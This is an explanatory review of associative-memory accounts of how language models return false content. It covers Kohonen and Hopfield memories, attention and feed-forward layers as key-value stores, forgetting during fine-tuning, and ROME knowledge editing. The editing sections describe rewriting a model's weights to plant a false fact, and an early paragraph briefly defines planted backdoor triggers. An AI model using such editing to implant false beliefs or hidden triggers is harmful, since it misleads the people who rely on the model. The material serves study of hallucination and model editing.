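# Mismatched keys and values as a source of false associations in language models

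## How an associative memory works and where a transformer has one

An associative memory is a store that returns content when given a cue resembling something in it, without needing an address. The idea comes from psychology. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a strawberry, which is enough to bring back the fruit's smell and taste. Researchers have worked on mathematical versions since the 1960s. Interest has revived because parts of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, carry out the same computation.

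That likeness suggests an explanation for several faults of language models in which a cue seems to call up content that does not belong to it. A model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact. A trigger is an input pattern that switches on a behaviour the model does not otherwise show, and a backdoor is a trigger that somebody has planted, together with its behaviour, in a model that otherwise acts normally. No single established theory covers all of these faults. Several research groups have separately developed versions of the idea, using different mathematics and only partly overlapping vocabulary.

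Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Somebody wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home, even though they have presumably learned that washing a car requires the car. The researchers propose that training text often pairs short distances with walking, so the distance brings up the usual advice, while the words "car wash", which should decide the answer, have too little influence.

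An associative memory stores pairs, each made up of a key and a value. It compares the keys with a query, which is the cue in a form that can be compared with them. This comparison determines how strongly each pair responds, and the value is what the memory returns. Similarly, the entries in a book's index help a reader find the right page but contain none of its text, so the entries are like keys and the text is like the values. In the car-wash case, the question is the query, the short distance acts as a key, and the advice to walk is its value.

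### A store made of sums

The simplest mathematical version is more than fifty years old. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, represented each key and each value as a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and stored all the pairs on top of one another in a single matrix. To store a pair, multiply every entry of the value by every entry of the key. The resulting table is the outer product of the two vectors, and the memory simply adds it to whatever the matrix already holds. Leaving out a scaling constant, and writing kᵢ for the keys and vᵢ for the values, the store is

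M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

To read the memory, multiply the matrix by a query q:

Mq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + … + (kₙ·q)vₙ

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles, and for vectors of length one it equals the cosine of the angle between them. Reading therefore returns a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the inner product of its key and the query, rather than looking up a single pair.

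If the query is exactly k₁, the first term gives the wanted value. The other terms are what Kohonen called crosstalk, and they can push the result in either direction. Crosstalk disappears if all the keys are at right angles to one another. But at most d keys with d entries each can meet this condition, so a memory built by this rule can hold at most d pairs without crosstalk. It will usually hold fewer, because nothing forces the keys to be at right angles.

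This spreading-out also makes the memory hard to break. In Kohonen's computer simulation, patterns of 140 elements served as their own keys, and the memory used 4,000 randomly wired elements instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix. Fragments of two stored patterns still recalled most of each one. A fragment works as a cue because it overlaps with the whole pattern. Overlap also causes crosstalk, so a designer cannot get this tolerance without risking crosstalk.

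### Why keys and values differ

An associative memory is auto-associative if each pattern is its own key, and hetero-associative if it links a key to a value different from the key. The best-known auto-associative memory is the Hopfield network, described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982). Hopfield's example is a reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the complete reference, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

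A Hopfield network consists of units that are either on or off. The connection between two units records how often they agree across the stored patterns. The network starts in a state that represents the cue. At random moments, each unit adds up the signals from the others and switches on or off depending on whether the total passes a threshold. If the connections are symmetric, every switch lowers a quantity that Hopfield defined by analogy with the energy of a magnet, so the network must eventually settle into a stable state. The memories are stored as stable states. A network of N units can hold about 0.15N patterns before recall errors become severe. Some stable states match no stored pattern. With 30 units and five patterns, which is close to that limit, about 10% of random starts ended in a stable state of no obvious meaning.

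Hopfield also contrasted his network with linear memories such as Kohonen's. If a cue is 0.6 of one stimulus and 0.4 of another, a linear memory returns a blend of both outputs in those proportions, which is usually meaningless. Hopfield's network will most likely settle on the first output alone, which is an improvement as long as that output is the right one.

An auto-associative memory uses the same vector to represent a memory's content and to retrieve it, but these two uses require different properties. If a driver parks in the same garage every day, today's memory of parking has almost the same content as yesterday's, so accurate records of the two should be nearly identical. To find today's memory, though, the driver needs something that sets it apart. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, make this the main argument for separate keys and values, since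 a system with both can make its keys easy to tell apart while keeping its values faithful to the content.

Gershman and colleagues illustrated this with a toy model whose keys and values started as randomly scattered points in a plane. Each key-value pair belonged to one of two classes. The model received one of its own keys as a query and had to return (0, 1) for one class and (1, 0) for the other. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by small corrections, could move both keys and values. The keys of the two classes moved into opposite quadrants, where inner products separate them well, while the values moved to the required outputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0). A run with three classes gave similar results. The toy model shows what training favours when nothing else constrains it, but not that brains or language models are built this way. Gershman and colleagues propose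 that the hippocampus holds keys and the neocortex holds values, though they describe the links as speculative. They cite as support a finding that hippocampal representations of overlapping routes become less similar as an animal or person learns to distinguish the routes.

A key need not resemble its value, and in a good associative memory the two often should differ. An error occurs only when a cue retrieves a value that does not belong to that cue.

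### A worked example

Two pairs are enough to watch that happen. The first pair has key (1, 0) and value (1, 0). The second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (0, 1). Both keys have length one, and their overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Suppose also that the memory has met the second pair twice, so that it sits in the store at strength 2. The matrix is then

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + 2v₂k₂ᵀ, with rows (1, 0) and (1.2, 1.6)

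Suppose the query is the first key. Each pair contributes its strength times its key's overlap with the query times its value. The first pair contributes 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0), and the second contributes 2 × 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0, 1.2). The memory returns their sum, (1, 1.2). If the larger entry decides the answer, the answer is the second value, which is wrong, even though the query matched the first key perfectly and the first pair was stored correctly.

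The wrong answer required both the overlap and the second pair's greater strength. If the second pair had strength 1, the result would have been (1, 0.6), which is contaminated but still points to the right answer. The answer becomes wrong once that strength exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

A different storage rule can remove the problem. *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators* (Kohonen and Ruohonen, 1973) uses least squares, choosing the matrix that minimises the total squared error over all the pairs, instead of adding up outer products. The paper proves that recall is then perfect whenever the keys are linearly independent, that is, when no key is a weighted sum of the others. Once the pairs outnumber the entries of a key, this cannot work for every pair, and least squares gives only the best approximation. For the two keys above, the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25)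 returns (1, 0) for the first key and (0, 1) for the second, even though their overlap is still 0.6. Finding two overlapping keys in a network is therefore not in itself evidence that one corrupts the other, because training may have compensated for the overlap.

Another remedy leaves the pairs alone and changes how overlaps turn into weights. The softmax function multiplies each overlap by a sharpness β, raises e to the result, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. With the strength of a pair as a prior weight, the first pair receives

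e^β / (e^β + 2e^(0.6β)) = 1 / (1 + 2e^(−0.4β))

At sharpness β = 1, the right value gets a weight of about 0.43, so the memory returns roughly (0.43, 0.57) and the wrong value still has more weight. At β = 5, the right value's weight rises to about 0.79. The two weights are equal at β = ln 2 / 0.4, about 1.73, where the first key's better match cancels the second key's two-to-one advantage.

Greater sharpness can make retrieval worse when the query is noisy. If noise turns the first key into the query (0.8, 0.6), the query's overlap is 0.8 with the first key and 0.96 with the second. The right pair then gets about 0.30 of the weight at sharpness 1 and only 0.18 at sharpness 5. Gershman and colleagues make the general point that returning only the best match is ideal without noise, but it allows a small disturbance of the query to cause a large error.

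### Attention and feed-forward layers

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. A typical layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each position separately. Both sublayers have the form of an associative memory, but they store different information.

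In attention, three trained matrices turn the vector at each position into a key, a value and a query. The output at the current position, with query q, is

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

and d is the number of entries in a key. This is the softmax memory of the worked example with sharpness 1/√d. The formula has no separate prior weight, but two positions with identical keys and values count double, as if one pair had strength 2. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, derived the same formula from the other direction. They built a Hopfield network with continuous states and showed that its update rule becomes transformer attention once a further matrix converts the retrieved patterns into values. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, describe attention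 as a short-term memory of the current context. It can hold the name of a person whom the text has just introduced, and the model discards it when the text is finished.

Feed-forward layers keep what training has put into the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer, leaving out constant terms, as

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V = Σᵢ f(kᵢ·x)vᵢ

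Here x comes from the residual stream and acts as the query. Each row of the first weight matrix K is a key, the matching row of the second matrix V is its value, and f is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In one of the paper's examples, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and its value favours "while" as the next word. The model studied had 16 layers with 4,096 pairs each, or 65,536 in all. Annotators, who were graduate students in language processing, found at least one recognisable pattern behind each of the 160 keys sampled. But even in the upper layers, a value's top prediction matched the word that followed the text that activated its key most strongly in at most 3.5% of pairs. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and the layer's output is the sum of their contributions.

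One difference between the two formulas matters for false answers. Attention weights always add up to 1, so attention returns something even when no key fits the query. In the worked example, the query (0, −1) has zero overlap with the first key and −0.8 with the second, but at sharpness 5 the softmax memory still gives the first pair 96% of the weight. A feed-forward layer with ReLU would return zero, because neither overlap is positive.

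Many newer models complicate the picture with a gate. In the version that Zhong and colleagues analyse, called SwiGLU, each pair has an additional weight vector gᵢ:

FF(x) = Σᵢ (gᵢ·x) Swish(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The gate can amplify a pair's response, suppress it, or reverse its sign. Inspecting kᵢ alone in such a model is therefore not enough to tell whether the pair responds, because the response also depends on the gate.

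The two kinds of memory also differ in how many pairs they can hold before the unwanted terms outweigh the wanted one. For N pairs with random, independent keys, Zhong and colleagues estimate the ratio of noise to signal as N/d for Kohonen's linear memory, N/2d with ReLU, and N/exp(2(√d − 1)) with the exponential weights of attention. For keys with 64 entries (d = 64), noise would equal signal at 64 pairs in the linear memory, 128 with ReLU, and about 1.2 million with exponential weights. Hsu's lecture slides *Associative memories* (2025) show a similar contrast using a different method. A one-step linear memory with a threshold holds on the order of d/log d pairs, while exponential weighting makes the number grow exponentially with d.

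Zhong and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers can use the less precise rule because imprecision lets a layer pack many unrelated facts into the same space, though it makes recall noisier. Their evidence is one experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which a sharper function in the feed-forward layers made individual units easier to interpret but lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. That single comparison is weak support. In real models, similar things, such as two cities or two physicists, tend to have similar keys, so estimates that assume random keys are probably too optimistic in the cases where confusion matters most.

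### Ways to return the wrong content

Leakage occurs when a cue for one pair returns part of another pair's value because their keys overlap, as in the result (1, 1.2). Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) describe leakage between facts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught models to locate invented places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", in real countries. In their account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two names' keys. A random identifier's key overlaps less with Milan's, so using one in place of the name should shift the answer for Milan far less.

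In wrong-key selection, the right pair is intact, but a competing key responds more strongly. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks whether Rod Stewart or Eric Clapton is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. The second condition excludes Clapton, but the language model chooses him anyway, possibly because its training tied him more closely to the record label. In the paper's model, the odds between two answers depend on how common each key was in training, multiplied by how closely the query is tied to it. The same arithmetic applies to the softmax example, where the right pair starts at odds of 1 to 2 and its better match multiplies them by e^(0.4β). The resulting odds are 0.75 at sharpness β = 1 and 3.7 at β = 5.

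In an ordinary network too, a key-value pair can, in a sense, remain stored but not be retrieved. Gershman and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then trained it only on pictures of T-shirts and trousers. Its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to about 9%. A linear layer trained by gradient descent is equal to its starting weights plus a sum of key-value pairs, one for every training step, with the layer's input as the key and the error signal as the value. The researchers made the network classify digits again, without retraining, by multiplying the keys from the digit phase by a constant. This required a record of which training steps had dealt with digits. Terms in a sum can also cancel one another, so the claim that the digit pairs were still stored depends partly on counting the terms separately.

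Wrong binding means that a key is stored with a value that does not belong to it, because of bad data or tampering. A cue then matches the right key but retrieves the wrong value. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this deliberately by rewriting the weights of one feed-forward layer, for instance to make a model associate the Space Needle with Paris. In the worked example, suppose the first key had been stored with the value (0, 1). Both pairs would then hold the same value, so the softmax memory would return (0, 1) at every sharpness, and only rewriting the first pair would correct the error.

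Last, a memory can show false recognition, treating a cue as familiar although it never stored the requested content. The query (0.8, 0.6), which earlier stood for a noisy copy of the first key, could equally be the cue for a third pair that was never stored. Its overlap of 0.96 with the second key would pass most tests of familiarity. People make a comparable error. Gershman and colleagues review studies in which a more familiar-looking question strengthened the feeling of knowing the answer without improving recall. They take this as a sign that matching a query to keys can be separate from retrieving a value.

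The answer alone rarely shows which fault has occurred, because a language model reduces its final scores to a single token at each step. If it answers "Greece" for Milan, the scores may have reflected a blend of values in which Greece was slightly ahead, a clear win for a competing key, or a false fact learned perfectly. Leakage and wrong-key selection can also overlap. At sharpness 1, the softmax memory both blends the values and favours the wrong one, while at high sharpness it returns almost entirely one value.

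### What "key" refers to

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "key", which may refer to different objects in different papers.

| Work | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, on attention | A vector computed from a token in the current context | A second vector computed from the same token |
| Geva and colleagues | A row of the first weight matrix in a feed-forward layer | The matching row of the second matrix |
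| Meng and colleagues | The activity inside a feed-forward layer at the last token of a subject's name | A layer output that encodes a fact about the subject |
| Kaplan and colleagues | The model's internal representation of a subject | The output direction of the answer |
| Hu and colleagues; Tong and colleagues | A hidden variable in a probability model | No stored vector; the key leads to a task or relation, which yields the answer |

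The second and third rows are the easiest to confuse because both describe feed-forward layers. For Geva and colleagues, a key is a fixed weight vector that belongs to one unit. Meng and colleagues treat the whole second weight matrix as one of Kohonen's linear memories, and their key is the full list of responses f(kᵢ·x) that a subject's name produces across all the units. Each response is the weight given to one of Geva's key-value pairs. Two subjects' keys in Meng's sense can therefore overlap heavily even if no two of Geva's keys in the layer resemble each other. Kaplan and colleagues' memory matrix describes the input-output behaviour of the whole network, and no single layer has to contain it.

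In the probability models, no one can locate a key in the weights. Hu and colleagues define a key as a salient pattern in the prompt that hints at the task, and later use the word for the candidate answers the model must choose between. Tong and colleagues infer the influence of hidden keys by neutralising visible keywords, such as a profession or an award, and measuring how the model's preference between two names shifts.

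## The view that overlapping keys corrupt stored facts

On this view, a language model keeps its facts in one shared store, where facts with similar keys depend on the same weights. A cue for one fact therefore also slightly activates others with similar keys, and learning a new fact changes similar old ones. The model usually still gives the right answer, but it gives a false one when interference from similar facts exceeds the right answer's lead.

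### False memories between stored patterns

In a Hopfield network, where every pattern is its own key, interference between patterns limits how many the network can store. Hopfield estimated the limit at 0.15N patterns for a network of N neurons, and later analysis refined this to about 0.138N. Interference can also make the network settle into a false state that mixes several patterns. Barra, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?*, study a remedy called dreaming, in which the network adjusts its connections while it is not processing cues.

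Directions that many patterns share cause most of the crosstalk, and they have large eigenvalues λ in the patterns' correlation matrix. Dreaming multiplies the weight of each direction by (1 + t)/(1 + tλ), where t is the length of the sleep. At t = 9, a widely shared direction with λ = 4 keeps 27% of its original weight, and one with λ = 0.5 rises to 182%. In simulations of three-layer networks, noisy blended cues trapped the layers in false states, and a moderate amount of dreaming made correct recall considerably more common.

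False states can also arise in a memory that is nowhere near full. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, gave each stored pattern ξᵢ a limited range of influence. Leaving out a small constant, the energy of a state x is

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ max(0, 1 − (β/2)‖x − ξᵢ‖²)

A pattern therefore has no effect on states farther away than √(2/β). Where the ranges of several patterns overlap, a new energy minimum can form at their average. For example, two patterns at 0 and 1 on a line, each with a range of 0.8, don't reach each other, so both remain exact memories. But both reach the midpoint, where the sum inside the logarithm is about 1.22, compared with 1 at each pattern, so the false memory at 0.5 has lower energy than the two real ones.

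Hoover and colleagues call such minima the memory-system analogue of hallucinations, because they resemble meaningful combinations of stored facts but were never stored. In one experiment, a network stored 40 small pictures in compressed form. It retained all of them and also produced new ones, many of them plausible but blurry. The new pictures look plausible largely because the compression arranges the codes so that the average of two still decodes to a recognizable picture.

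The analogy is weaker for language models. The link between Hopfield networks and attention depends on exponential weights, and Hoover and colleagues prove that a memory with such weights cannot both keep all its patterns exactly and form extra memories. It forms blends only by losing the patterns it blends. Hoover and colleagues did not test a language model.

### How much overlap a store can tolerate

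A memory without any key overlap would be too small to be of much use to a language model. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how much a memory gains by allowing it. They gave each input x a random vector e_x of length one as its key and each answer y a random vector u_y, and added up the outer products as Kohonen did. If f(x) is the right answer for x, the score of answer y is

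score of y for x = Σ_z (u_y·u_f(z))(e_z·e_x)

where the sum runs over all N stored inputs z. For the right answer, the pair that belongs to x contributes 1. Nearly all the other terms are products of two accidental overlaps. Random vectors with d entries typically have an inner product of about 1/√d, so each product is about 1/d. The products have random signs, which means that N of them add up to only about √N/d. The noise stays below the signal until N approaches d².

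Nichani and colleagues prove that a d-by-d matrix can give the right answer for roughly d² inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the keys are at right angles, the limit is d. Zhong and colleagues estimate that noise equals signal in a linear memory at d pairs. Their estimate is much lower than d² because they count noise in every direction. A model that only has to pick the best-scoring answer can ignore most of that noise, since little of it points towards any one candidate.

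The d² result requires every input to have its own answer. If many inputs share an answer, as cities share a country, the capacity of a linear memory may fall to about d. Feed-forward layers have a higher capacity in this case. The researchers also prove that a one-layer transformer can pick out a subject and a relation from among noise words and always give the matching answer, provided the number of either its attention parameters or its feed-forward parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. When they trained such models, the number of facts recalled with at least 99% accuracy rose linearly with the total number of parameters.

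Random overlap between keys therefore does little damage, and it comes with storing many facts. Systematic overlap between the keys of similar subjects is a greater danger.

Nichani and colleagues also describe a stage of training that they call hallucination, but overlapping subjects do not cause it. They analysed a simplified transformer without softmax, in which every token's vector is at right angles to all the others. When subjects far outnumber relations, each relation appears in many more training examples than each subject, and the model learns the relations first. For a while, it answers a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. In one run, each relation had eight possible answers, and the loss paused at log 8, the value for a random guess among them, before falling to zero. An attention head with softmax and random vectors went through a similar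 stage. The model answers falsely because it has not yet learned what the subject contributes, so there is no stored fact about France for another fact to corrupt.

### How a new fact shifts an old one

Kaplan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for leakage in real language models. They study fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before.

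Researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known facts, which it could already recall, and 8,000 unknown facts, which it could not. Within one or two passes through the data, it learned the question format and correctly answered 93% of questions about known facts left out of the training data. Its accuracy on those questions then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

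The mathematics starts from Kohonen's matrix. If the key k_x is the model's internal representation of subject x, and u_y is the output direction of answer y, the score of y for x is u_y·Wk_x. Now suppose that the model takes one training step on a new fact with subject j and answer a. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, the gradient for each answer's score is the probability that the model currently gives to that answer, minus 1 if the answer is the correct one. A step of size η therefore changes the store by

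ΔW = η(u_a − ū)k_jᵀ

where ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This is an outer product again, with the new subject's key on one side and the remaining correction on the other. Multiplying by the key of an old subject h gives the effect on an old fact:

change in the score of y for h = η u_y·(u_a − ū) × (k_j·k_h)

The first factor depends on the answers, and the second is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. The old subject affects the product only through that overlap.

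Suppose the answer directions are at right angles and have length one, and the model at first gives the invented town of Bergadena a 10% chance of being in Greece and a 30% chance of being in Italy. A step towards Greece raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.9η times the overlap and lowers its score for Italy by 0.3η times the overlap. Italy's lead over Greece for Milan therefore shrinks by 0.84η if the overlap is 0.7, and by 0.12η if it is 0.1. As the model becomes certain that Bergadena is in Greece, both the correction and its effect on Milan shrink to zero.

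Many new facts with different answers push an old fact in different directions. The pushes partly cancel, much like the steps of a random walk. From this, Kaplan and colleagues derive a forgetting law:

probability of forgetting h ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d))), where S = M × the average of (k_j·k_h)²

Here m is the right answer's margin over the next-best answer before fine-tuning, M is the number of new facts, d is the number of entries in a key, and g is some decreasing function. The disturbance grows in proportion to the overlap but only with the square root of the number of new facts, so a hundred times as many facts should do as much harm as ten times the overlap.

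The law also implies that facts with a small margin are more fragile, and the results are consistent with this. Accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts that the model had answered correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others, compared with about 13 points for well-known facts measured against their level before fine-tuning.

### Invented names and random identifiers

To vary overlap directly, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model new facts about places that had either city-like names built from pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena, or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They used 1,000 to a million new facts, and the model learned all of them in every condition. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every scale.

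Another test used 10,000 facts and added two intermediate groups, in which pieces of random identifiers replaced one or two pieces of each name. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured the overlap with real cities in the model's last layer.

| New subjects | Average cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
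| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The four groups kept this order of overlap in every layer except the earliest. Changing the answers made little difference. With a million facts, the loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 points for random identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

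These results count against two other explanations. One is that the model runs out of capacity, so new facts push out old ones. If that were the main cause, a million random identifiers should have done about as much damage as a million names. The other is behaviour cloning, in which fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question and so teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows. But fine-tuning rewarded answers to unknown questions in the same way in every group, and the damage still differed greatly.

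A narrower kind of behaviour cloning remains possible, in which the model learns to guess a country for anything that looks like a city. This would affect Milan but not an identifier. The experiment cannot fully separate this explanation from key overlap, because the names that overlap most with real cities also look most like cities. A classifier trained to recognise cities from the model's representations ranked the four groups in the same order as key overlap did.

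Changes in the model's internal representations support the interference explanation, though not conclusively. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the representations of held-out subjects drifted in a middle layer, using one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new versions. Drift reached about 5% in all conditions as the model learned the question format. It stayed there when the new subjects were random identifiers, but rose to about 11% when they were name-like places. A general willingness to guess would not obviously explain why the representations of known cities drifted further only when the new subjects resembled them.

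### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues found that a method called self-distillation avoids most of the damage. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a frozen copy as a "teacher". During the rest of the training, they penalised the model for moving away from the teacher's next-token probabilities. This cut the loss on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the loss fell from 11 or 12 points to 2 or 3.

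Self-distillation ended with 91% accuracy on held-out facts, compared with 83% for the best weight-based method. The leakage formula suggests an explanation, since leakage consists of unwanted changes in answer scores and the self-distillation penalty acts directly on those scores. The penalty isn't computed on the held-out facts, but it is computed on known subjects with similar keys. An update that leaves the scores for those subjects alone will tend to leave the scores for the held-out facts alone too. A penalty on weight changes is less selective because the size of a change does not depend on which old keys it overlaps with.

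The researchers also applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at a time. With the teacher's 76 most probable tokens, the loss in the 10,000-fact test was about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, it was about 10 points, the same as with no penalty. This fits the idea that the harm comes from a few competing answers.

### Where the account falls short

Kaplan and colleagues say that their account predicts orderings, not exact amounts. The derivation treats the keys as fixed, although measurements show that they drift. It also assumes that no two new facts share an answer and that no held-out fact shares an answer with a new one. Neither assumption holds in the experiments, where the same countries appear repeatedly.

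Even the law's ranking of which sets of facts cause more forgetting depends on how one measures overlap. Using the cosines in the table, S for a million random identifiers is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places it cannot exceed 10,000, because no cosine is greater than 1. The law therefore predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, while the 10,000 names caused a drop of 10.3. Either the law fails when number and overlap vary together, or the raw cosine overstates the overlap that matters for identifiers, perhaps because nearly all representations share a large common component. The evidence is good that more overlap causes more forgetting when the number of facts is the same, but the evidence for the exact formula is much weaker.

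The answers may also matter more than these tests suggest. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a transformer that learned two separate sets of facts and was then trained on new facts alone. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as training continued on the same new facts, and later declined slowly. When only the location of the new answers was changed, the model forgot steadily instead. A small associative memory reproduced the collapse and recovery when its keys shared structure, its new answers were concentrated in one region, and normalisation rescaled its vectors. Under those conditions, fine-tuning shifts all the old representations together, which hides the facts without erasing them.

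Kaplan and colleagues spread their new facts almost evenly over the available countries, so they would not have seen an effect of concentrated answers. They also acknowledge that some of the forgotten facts may still be in the model. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* supports this in a pretrained language model, where removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts. Key overlap is still part of this explanation, but a wrong answer after fine-tuning does not show that the new fact overwrote the old one.

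### Editing a single fact

Fine-tuning disturbs old facts by accident, whereas knowledge editing tries to write one new fact and leave everything else alone. The best-known early method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Meng and colleagues used to place the Space Needle in Paris. Its key k*, the activity that the subject's name produces inside a feed-forward layer, varies with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over 50 short random beginnings. A search then finds a value v*, a layer output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. Finally, ROME changes the layer's second weight matrix from W to

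Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The added matrix is a single outer product, which is what "rank-one" means. C records how keys correlate in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. Reading the new matrix with k* returns exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This formula, like Kaplan and colleagues', multiplies a change in the value by an overlap. But the inverse of C reduces the weight of directions that many keys share, much as a long period of dreaming does in a Hopfield network.

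Suppose C is built from only the two keys in the earlier worked example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Then C⁻¹k* for the first key is (1, −0.75), and its inner product with the second key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. ROME could therefore rewrite the first pair without changing the value returned for the second key, although the keys overlap by 0.6. Without the correction, 60% of the change would also be added to the second key's value. As with least squares, this protection is only partial once there are more keys than entries in a key.

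The disturbance builds up over repeated edits. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) extends the same mathematics to a long series of edits and concludes that interference disappears only if the representations of different facts are at right angles. Nichani and colleagues' results suggest that a model with so little overlap could store far fewer facts.

### When the two keys do not match

Some edits caused far more damage than leaks. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that a single ROME edit could make each of the three models tested collapse. The researchers defined collapse as a perplexity above 1,000, where higher perplexity means that a model predicts text less well.

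*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently traced the problem to ROME's code. The published formula uses the averaged key throughout, but in some places the code used the key that the subject produces with no random text before it. If the two keys differ enough, the formula's divisor comes close to zero. In the worked example, if the averaged key is (1, 0) and the other key is (0.62, 0.785), the divisor falls from 1 to about 0.03, which makes the change to the weights roughly 32 times as large.

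Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, where the divisor averaged 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse and 9.60 for ordinary ones. The worst edit raised perplexity from 69 to about 26,000. When the averaged key was used consistently, the highest perplexity was 71.

In GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits concerned a subject that was a single token at the start of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so the first token can attend only to itself, and its representation differs sharply from that of the same token later in a text. Llama 2 was mostly unaffected because it automatically places a special token at the start, but when the researchers removed that token, the same kind of edit made it collapse.

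Using one key throughout kept the edits from damaging the models, but GPT-2 XL then gave the new answer in only 5% of the formerly harmful cases, although ordinary edits typically succeed more than 90% of the time. The new fact was stored under the averaged key, while the test question still produced the unaveraged one. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the question, success rose to 100%. The weights were identical in both tests, so the difference must have come from the query. Success on rephrased questions remained low, at 17%.

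Consistent keys did not stop ordinary leakage either. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J with the corrected code and tested whether other facts had survived. The model scored 80.6% when they applied each edit to a fresh copy, but 59.5% when they applied all the edits to the same copy. Even after all the edits, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for 97.9% of the edited facts.

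### Damage to neighbouring representations

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied how editing a fact affects the facts around it. They trained a small transformer on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings. Each of the 24 relations linked each entity to a neighbour one to four places away in one of the rings. The model's representations of the entities came to form rings too, and it could answer questions about combinations of relations it had never seen.

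The researchers then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. If the false answer was one place away from the true one, accuracy on other facts fell by about 2 points. At two places the loss was about 67 points, and at four it was about 75. The edits also distorted the rings, an effect the researchers call representation shattering, and false answers farther from the true one caused more distortion. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Among those edits, the amount of distortion accounted statistically for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

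ROME's formula gives a plausible reason why distance matters. The subject's key is the same whichever false answer the researchers choose, so its overlap with other keys does not change. But a more distant answer probably requires a larger change in the value, v* − Wk*, and the edit shifts the output for every overlapping key by a share of that change. Overlap would then determine which facts are at risk, and the size of the change would determine how much they are altered. Kaplan and colleagues found that the choice of answer had little effect, but they varied only the kind of label, not how far each new answer was from an old one.

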